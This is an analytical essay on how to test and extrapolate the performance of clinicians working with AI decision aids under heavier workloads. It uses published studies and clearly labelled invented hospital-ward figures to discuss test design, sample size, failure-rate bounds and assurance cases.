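*Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in a simulated emergency involving diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Twelve paediatric diabetes specialists, with an average of ten years' experience, each led a team treating the same simulated child. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and had access to the current treatment guidelines and a calculator.

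Afterwards the specialists rated the chatbot on a questionnaire that runs from −3 to +3. They found it novel (+1.4) but inefficient (−1.2), undependable (−1.1) and unclear (−1.05). In debriefings they said it added to their mental load. Its advice was long and often not specific to the patient, so they had to filter and check it when they had the least attention to spare. Someone on the team also had to keep typing in the accurate, time-stamped data that the chatbot needed.

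These opinions about the tool matter, but they don't establish how well the teams treated the child. Monzani and colleagues report no comparison with teams that worked without the chatbot, and they judged mental load from what the specialists said. The specialists were also the people least likely to need help, since they all belonged to the working group on the Italian treatment guidelines. A junior doctor working alone at night might find the same advice worth the effort of checking.

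The experiment can't show how performance changes with difficulty, because every team faced the same case. The chatbot might slow a team by the same two minutes in a mild case as in a severe one, or the delay might grow as the child deteriorates and the readings multiply. To find out, the researchers would need to run several versions of the case, each with and without the chatbot. These could include a sicker child, a misleading potassium result from a damaged blood sample, or a second patient arriving halfway through.

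The debriefings suggest measuring how long nurses spend checking the AI's advice. If checking takes time, it adds to their workload, and a forecast for a surge must include it.

### A test for a staffing surge

The nurse experiment varied AI error but not workload, and the field studies did not separate their results by workload. A hospital preparing for a flu week needs a test that varies both AI error and workload. The following design uses a simulated ward, and all its figures are invented.

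To set the scale of challenge, testers time nurses at an ordinary pace and find that each patient takes five minutes of work an hour. Four, six and eight patients therefore take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and twelve would fill the hour. Eleven patients would take 55 minutes, just under that calculated limit, and fourteen would take 70, which is over it. The testers run the three lighter loads first, write down their predictions for the other two, and only then run those.

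Each session includes the same two deteriorating patients at every load. The additional patients are stable, so that a drop in performance at fourteen patients can't be due to the testers adding harder cases. The AI score is correctly high for one of the two deteriorating patients and misleadingly low for the other. The testers swap the two patients' scores for half the nurses, so that the misleading score isn't tied to one patient. A stable patient gets a falsely high score in every session, because a nurse could otherwise do well by calling for help whenever the score was high.

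Sessions should last four hours. At fourteen patients, 70 minutes of work arrive every hour and the nurse can do 60, so the backlog grows by only ten minutes an hour. A one-hour session would end before the backlog did much harm. One of the two patients deteriorates in the first hour and the other in the fourth, and which one deteriorates first again varies between nurses.

Each nurse takes part only once because she would be on her guard in a second session. Five groups use the score, each at a different load. Two more groups work without it, one with eight patients and one with fourteen, to show how much of any loss is due to the load alone. With 40 nurses in each group, the test needs 280 nurses. That is a lot for one hospital but fewer than Morey, Rayo and Woods recruited through a university course.

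The main outcome is whether and how quickly the nurse calls for help for each deteriorating patient. Testers should record the delay itself as well as whether she met a deadline. They should also record the number of unnecessary calls, the ordinary work she postpones, and the time she spends on each request, which shows whether she is hurrying.

Suppose the first three rows below show results at the lighter loads. The last two rows give predictions for the heavier loads, based on two different ideas of what will happen.

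| Patients per nurse | Caught when the score is right | Caught when the score is wrong, if the trend continues | Caught when the score is wrong, if overload takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (tested) | 97% | 46% | 46% |
| 6 (tested) | 96% | 43% | 43% |
| 8 (tested) | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| 11 (predicted) | 93.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 14 (predicted) | 92% | 31% | 10% |

The overload prediction comes from the timings. At fourteen patients, ten minutes of work go undone every hour, enough for two patients. A nurse who works strictly in score order, highest first, will never reach the bottom two, and a misleadingly low score could put the deteriorating patient there. Real nurses are less strict, so the prediction is 10 per cent instead of zero. A deteriorating patient whose score is correct should be almost as safe as before, because the nurse sees him first.

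With 40 nurses monitoring fourteen patients each, the margin of error around 31 per cent is about 14 points. That is small enough for the test to tell the two predictions apart, but only because it separates patients with right scores from those with wrong ones. If the score is right for about 90 per cent of deteriorating patients, nurses with fourteen patients would catch about 86 per cent of all deteriorating patients on the first prediction and 84 per cent on the second. A hospital that looked only at this overall share would almost certainly miss the collapse.

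If performance doesn't collapse at fourteen patients, the overload theory could be wrong, or the nurses could have sped up, which the recorded times would show. At four minutes per patient instead of five, fourteen patients would take 56 minutes of each hour.

Scripted scores can't adequately test a system like CONCERN, whose output depends on what nurses record. Testers would have to run the real software on the participants' own entries, so that its output gets better or worse with their attention. They could also repeat the fourteen-patient sessions with a response team that is already busy elsewhere, since a nurse who spots the right patient may still have to wait for help.

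A hospital with only 60 volunteers could run the sessions that include the score, with 30 nurses handling eight patients each and 30 handling fourteen. Among patients with misleading scores, it would probably detect a fall from 40 to 10 per cent, but it could not distinguish a fall from 40 to 31 per cent from chance. The hospital might therefore detect a sharp drop in performance under the heavier load, but it could not measure a gradual decline.

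## What evidence justifies trusting an extrapolation

Suppose a hospital has tested its nurses and their AI score with four to eight patients per nurse, and wants to know how they will do with eleven. Several curves will fit the results and give different answers. Whichever curve the analyst picks, the answer depends on four premises about the gap between eight patients and eleven:

- The scale keeps its meaning, so an extra patient adds the same difficulty as before.
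- No breakpoint lies in the gap.
- People keep relying on the AI in the same way.
- The AI keeps failing in the same way.

The trial can't establish any of these, because it stopped at eight. But the hospital can look for signs that one of them is false without waiting for a surge. (The ward figures in this section are again invented.)

### How each premise can fail

A scale of difficulty can stop measuring the same thing partway along if a second factor changes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians, over a third of them still final-year students, classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The AI was right about 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the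 third ten and none of the last ten. Joint accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten to 58 per cent in the last. But in the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction, so they can't tell which of the two changes reduced accuracy more.

When there are only two possible answers, an AI that is right half the time is about as useful as a coin flip. If it is always wrong, anyone who notices can get every case right by doing the opposite. Extending a curve fitted between 90 and 50 per cent accuracy down to zero would miss this reversal and predict further decline.

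The hospital can check the scale by timing the work on the ward. Suppose each patient took five minutes of work an hour in the trial but seven in past surges, when patients were sicker. Eleven of the sicker patients need about as much work as fifteen trial patients, so the analyst should read the prediction off the curve at fifteen patients.

Timings also help testers predict breakpoints, because they show how many patients would fill the nurse's hour. An extrapolation that stays below that number is safer than one that crosses it. Testers can't calculate a similar limit on a scale of AI accuracy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* mentions a critical threshold of 70 to 75 per cent reliability, below which an aid may leave people worse off than no aid. This threshold is a break-even point, where the lines for performance with and without the aid cross. Two straight lines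 can cross, so a break-even point doesn't show that the slope of either line changes. To find a change of slope, testers need results on both sides of it.

There is good evidence that people change how much they rely on automation. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, they depend on it more as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement warrants. The display also matters. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people's hit rate was 93 per cent with the more reliable automation and 88 per cent with the less reliable one, but the difference was not significant with the most transparent display. People may also adjust in the wrong direction. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more for unfamiliar kinds of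 data, where it performed worse.

Testers can check this premise by measuring how often nurses are right when the score is right, and when it is wrong, at every load in the trial. If either rate changes between four and eight patients, an analyst shouldn't assume it stays constant up to eleven.

An AI's errors can change in kind as well as in number. The same paper on delegation describes older language models that had learned three fallible shortcuts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models' accuracy fell to about chance on examples where the shortcuts failed. Similarly, a ward score might have learned to treat a lack of recent blood tests as a sign of health, which would mislead staff when the laboratory falls behind and sick patients also lack recent results.

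This premise is the easiest to test, because the hospital can run the score on stored records from a past surge without involving any nurses. It should check how many patients the score misses, which ones, and why. If the errors are a new kind, the hospital needs a new joint test. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) found that, across three tasks, results differed clearly between examples like the AI's training data and examples unlike it.

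### Predicting the hardest level already tested

The most direct way to check an extrapolation is to predict the results at the hardest tested level using only the results from easier levels. Suppose the hospital also runs simulated shifts with twelve patients per nurse. The analyst sets those results aside, fits each curve to the results for four, six and eight patients, and records its prediction for twelve. In the twelve-patient shifts, the nurses and the score caught 78 per cent of deteriorating patients.

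| Curve | Prediction for twelve patients | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 83% | 5 points too high |
| Logistic curve | 77% | 1 point too low |
| Line with a breakpoint at nine | 63.5% | 14.5 points too low |
| No change from eight patients | 89% | 11 points too high |

The last row is a benchmark. A curve that can't beat it is worse than assuming that the extra patients make no difference.

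The logistic curve's prediction is closest to the result, but the result doesn't rule out the straight line. With 400 deteriorating patients at each load, the difference between the line's prediction and the result has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance could explain an error of five. With 4,000 at each load, the margin would be just over two points, and the same error would rule out the straight line. The breakpoint at nine is ruled out with either sample size.

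The hospital should choose the candidate curves, and decide how large an error it will tolerate, before anyone looks at the results at a load of twelve patients. If it then adopts the logistic curve because that curve best fits those results, they can't also serve as independent confirmation of the curve. Holding back a random fifth of the patients at every load, instead of all the results at twelve, would only test how well the curve fits between four and twelve.

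Even a successful prediction supports only extrapolations of similar distance under similar conditions. The table cannot rule out a breakpoint at thirteen patients, because its numbers would be the same with or without one.

There appears to be no published study that fits a curve of human-AI performance to easier levels and scores its prediction of the hardest. The nearest is an appendix to Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, which tests whether a rule for combining human and AI forecasts carries over to a new topic. The rule is:

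Combined forecast = b₀ + b₁ × human forecast + b₂ × AI forecast

Byun and Wilder set the three weights using every topic but one, then forecast the topic they had left out. For comparison, they also set the weights using half of the left-out topic and forecast the other half. They did this for four topics from a forecasting benchmark and ten from social science experiments.

The borrowed weights did worse than a topic's own weights on nine of the 14 topics, often only slightly. They did better on questions about prices, with an average squared error of 0.18 against 0.34, perhaps because they came from more data. On experiments about attitudes to immigration, their error was six times as large. Byun and Wilder also tested whether a change in how closely the human and AI forecasts moved together could warn of poor results before the outcomes were known. Such a change sometimes accompanied a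 poor result on the benchmark, but not consistently on the social science topics.

This test gives reason to doubt that a relationship between human and AI errors will hold when the subject changes. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the topics were not ordered by difficulty. The test also couldn't show how people's reliance on AI changes, because a formula combined the human and AI judgments.

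The heart-sound data are public, so anyone could fit a curve to the first 30 recordings and predict the last ten. But because of the mismatched pictures, a bad prediction wouldn't show whether the curve was wrong or the scale had changed.

### People and cases are both samples

A successful prediction is also weak evidence if it was tested on only a few unusual patients. Suppose nurses are right 80 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between nurses and 15 points between cases. The next table gives the margin of error for their average accuracy on all similar cases.

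| Nurses | Cases each | Judgements | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 9.3 points |
| 125 | 40 | 5,000 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.2 points |

The nurse experiment had 462 participants but only ten cases, so it provides little evidence about other patients. Doubling the number of nurses would barely reduce the margin of error, because the uncertainty comes from having so few cases. A tenth as many nurses with ten times as many cases would more than halve it. In the heart-sound study, the AI was wrong about only one of the first ten recordings, so all the study's evidence on how physicians handle errors by a mostly reliable AI comes from a single recording.

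An analysis has to treat people and cases as separate samples. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) does something similar with people and AI models, pairing 145 participants with 20 models. Each participant and each model appears in many pairs, so the statistics allow for variation in both. The choice of what to treat as a sample can change a conclusion. When Riedl and Weidmann treated test questions as a sample, the advantage of working with AI no longer generalised for logical reasoning.

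Rare failures take far more data to measure than common ones. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is roughly 3 divided by n. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure in those 30,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

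Trials can bound a system's failure rate only if they are independent and come from the conditions of interest. Three hundred trials with the same ten nurses are not independent, and thirty thousand trials without a failure at eight patients per nurse put no bound on the failure rate at fourteen patients per nurse.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied this kind of reasoning to civil aircraft, whose critical systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run without failure, they derive this formula:

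Chance of no failure in the next t hours = hours already run / (hours already run + t)

By this formula, a system that has run without failing has a one-half chance of running for as long again without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A hospital needs far fewer, but after 300 failure-free hours of simulated surge, the chance of getting through a 168-hour flu week without a failure is still only 64 per cent.

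Someone with good reasons to expect success can start from a more favourable assumption, but those reasons need evidence too. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, if a method of building software has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, someone who began with no other knowledge of the method would put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A hospital whose last five AI tools all coped with their first surge could therefore put the chance for the sixth at 86 per cent, if it regards the six as similar.

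Debugging has diminishing returns. In testing data from a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults early. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that their 1993 argument had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it had changed since 1993 because faster computers allowed much more simulated testing. But this made doubts about whether the test equipment was trustworthy more important. Similarly, a hospital could run a million simulated shifts overnight and get a tiny margin of error, but still not know whether real nurses behave like the simulated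 ones.

### Evidence beyond test scores

Understanding why performance falls can support a claim that would otherwise need an impractical number of trials. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) advises US defence testers that they can't draw conclusions about untested scenarios without a model of how the system makes decisions.

A proposed mechanism deserves more trust if it makes a prediction that could easily have been wrong. Suppose a hospital thinks nurses become overloaded at twelve patients because each patient takes five minutes of a nurse's time per hour. Cutting one minute of hourly paperwork per patient should then raise the overload point to fifteen. If nurses still fall behind at twelve, time is not the whole explanation.

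Near misses are another source of evidence. On the ward, a near miss is a patient the nurse caught even though the score stayed low. The hospital can search its records for calls for help about patients below the alert threshold, rather than rely on busy staff to report near misses. It should also count the patients with low scores whom nobody caught in time, because a fall in near misses alone could mean either that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that nurses are catching fewer of them.

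From the two counts, the hospital can calculate the share of the AI's misses that nurses catch at each staffing level. Suppose nurses caught 40 of the 100 patients the AI missed on ordinary shifts and 6 of the 20 it missed on surge shifts. The surge figure of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points, but it comes from real surges rather than simulated ones.

After introducing the AI, the hospital has to keep checking that the assumptions behind its extrapolation still hold, and it can't rely on the tool's users to do this. When Schlicker and colleagues questioned their participants afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions, using tools that monitor many patients at once.

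Outcomes alone give a slow warning. If a ward has 20 deteriorating patients a week and normally misses 10 per cent of them, it misses two in an average week. Doubling the miss rate would raise that average to four, but even at the normal rate, four or more misses occur by chance about one week in eight. The flu week would be over before the hospital could be confident that the rate had changed. The share of laboratory results missing and the age of the oldest unanswered request can show trouble within hours.

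The hospital should retest after any change to the AI model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that small changes to training data, model parameters, configuration or surroundings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. The hospital can first run the new model on all the old test cases and give nurses the cases where its advice has changed. If the advice has changed in many cases, or if the new model presents it differently, the hospital should measure nurses' reliance again from the beginning. It should also do this when temporary staff replace nurses who know the score well, even if the software is unchanged.

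Porter and colleagues also recommend treating systems that are hard to certify like medical residents, who start with the least risky work under supervision and gain independence as they show competence. A hospital could let each nurse take nine patients with a colleague standing by, study the results, and only then try ten. Each step replaces a short extrapolation with a measurement. This works for planned increases, but a surge may raise the load from eight patients to fourteen in two days, which is too fast to test each step.

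### Putting the evidence into an argument

A hospital with timings, simulator results and near-miss records still has to explain how they support a claim about eleven patients. Engineers of critical systems do this with an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes a demanding version for AI.

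Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what testers measured from the useful claim that someone wants to make. The hospital measured that nurses in a simulator caught 89 per cent of deteriorating patients when each nurse had eight patients. The useful claim is that nurses on the ward will catch at least 75 per cent when each has eleven. They write that AI evaluation needs theories for going "from something measured to something useful". For the ward, that theory would consist of the curve, the four premises and the reasons for believing them.

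The argument must also record doubts, called *defeaters*. One defeater might be that nurses stop checking low-scoring patients once they have more than eight. The hospital must refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This makes it harder to leave a premise unstated, which is probably the method's main benefit here.

Evidence supports a claim only if it favours that claim over its rivals. The results for four to eight patients do not support the claim that there is no breakpoint at nine, because they fit equally well whether or not there is one.

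Bloomfield and Rushby want an assessment to end with two judgements, one about how safe the system is and one about how confident people can be in that conclusion. "At least 75 per cent at eleven patients, with 80 per cent confidence" is more honest than "84.5 per cent at eleven patients". The confidence figure is partly expert judgement, but readers can at least challenge it.

Bloomfield and Rushby would accept an argument only if nobody can think of new information that would change its conclusion. A prediction for fourteen patients could hardly meet such a high standard, since one bad simulated shift might change anyone's mind. It may be better to avoid needing the prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe guards that keep a system inside the region where it is known to be safe. For example, the hospital could call in extra staff whenever a nurse reaches ten patients. It would then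 need evidence that the staff arrive in time, which it can get from unannounced drills.

### When the crisis is not a harder version of the test

All this evidence concerns challenges that someone thought to put on a scale of difficulty. David Woods's work on brittleness suggests that many real crises, such as early COVID-19, are not on any such scale. In those crises, a hospital ward's performance depends on whether its staff can reorganise in time, which a performance curve doesn't measure.

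Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software by a different argument. Engineers can test a bridge under an excessive load and be more confident about ordinary loads, because a heavier load is more of the same stress. Software usually fails because of "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", so a system that survives a heavy load may still fail on an unusual input under a light load. They considered software stress tests useful mainly for finding faults, not for estimating how dependable the software is.

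Current methods for evaluating AI provide little evidence for extrapolating beyond the tested range. The National Academies distinguish reliability in expected conditions, robustness to slight departures from them, and resilience to the unexpected. They write that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on reliability, have recently paid more attention to robustness, and have largely not addressed resilience.

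A defender of performance curves can reply that the curves are useful even if they don't predict the crisis. They can show which of two designs declines more slowly and when a ward has little capacity left.

Ordinary experiments can rank designs within the tested range. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025), for example, all-human teams increased their lead over teams with an apparent AI member, secretly controlled by a human expert, as the task got harder. But a ranking may change in new conditions, as it did when Singh and Szajnfarber enlarged the map in their minefield simulation. Some of their human-AI combinations also performed outside the range between the human alone and the AI alone, so testing those two baselines wouldn't have bounded the combinations' performance.

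The same problem may have appeared with real people in the heart-sound study. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which the researchers expected to help. The two groups did about equally well over the whole session. On the last ten recordings, those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were right 65 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the others, so they had probably done slightly worse than the others on the earlier recordings. The gap on the last ten has a margin of error of about 14 points, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to choose a design by its results in easy conditions.

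The warning about thin margins is more reliable. If nurses are already busy for 55 minutes of every hour, almost any unforeseen event that takes up their time will overload them, whether it is a new virus or a burst pipe. But having 30 minutes of every hour to spare won't help nurses if they all trust a score that has stopped working. So a curve can give good grounds for worry about an unforeseen crisis, but much weaker grounds for reassurance.

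### What each claim needs

The claims below are ordered from easiest to hardest to support. Each needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the relevant earlier claims.

1. *Design A declines more slowly than design B within the tested range.* Testers need results for both designs on the same cases, at three or more levels of challenge, and a statistical test of the difference between the slopes. Finding a significant gap at the hard level and none at the easy level is not enough.
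2. *The same is true for other people and other patients within that range.* The study needs many cases at each level as well as many people, and an analysis that treats both as samples. A repeat with new cases would be better still.
3. *Design A will still be ahead at a slightly harder level.* Every plausible curve should give the same ranking there, and the curves should have predicted the hardest tested level correctly. Testers also need evidence that reliance and the AI's errors are not changing in a way that favours design B.
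4. *Joint performance will stay above a stated minimum at an untested level.* Every plausible curve, including its margin of error, has to stay above the minimum. The hospital needs a measured mechanism, such as minutes of work per hour, that puts any overload beyond that level. It also needs the AI's results on stored data from comparable conditions.
5. *Performance will collapse at about a particular level.* Testers need a mechanism that predicts the location and a test that moves it, such as removing paperwork to see whether overload comes later. They should then run simulated shifts on both sides of the predicted breakpoint.
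6. *The failure rate at an untested level is a particular number.* No curve fitted to easier levels can establish this by itself. An estimate accurate to within five points takes a few hundred independent cases at the level in question, and showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 without a failure. Once testers have collected them, the level is no longer untested.
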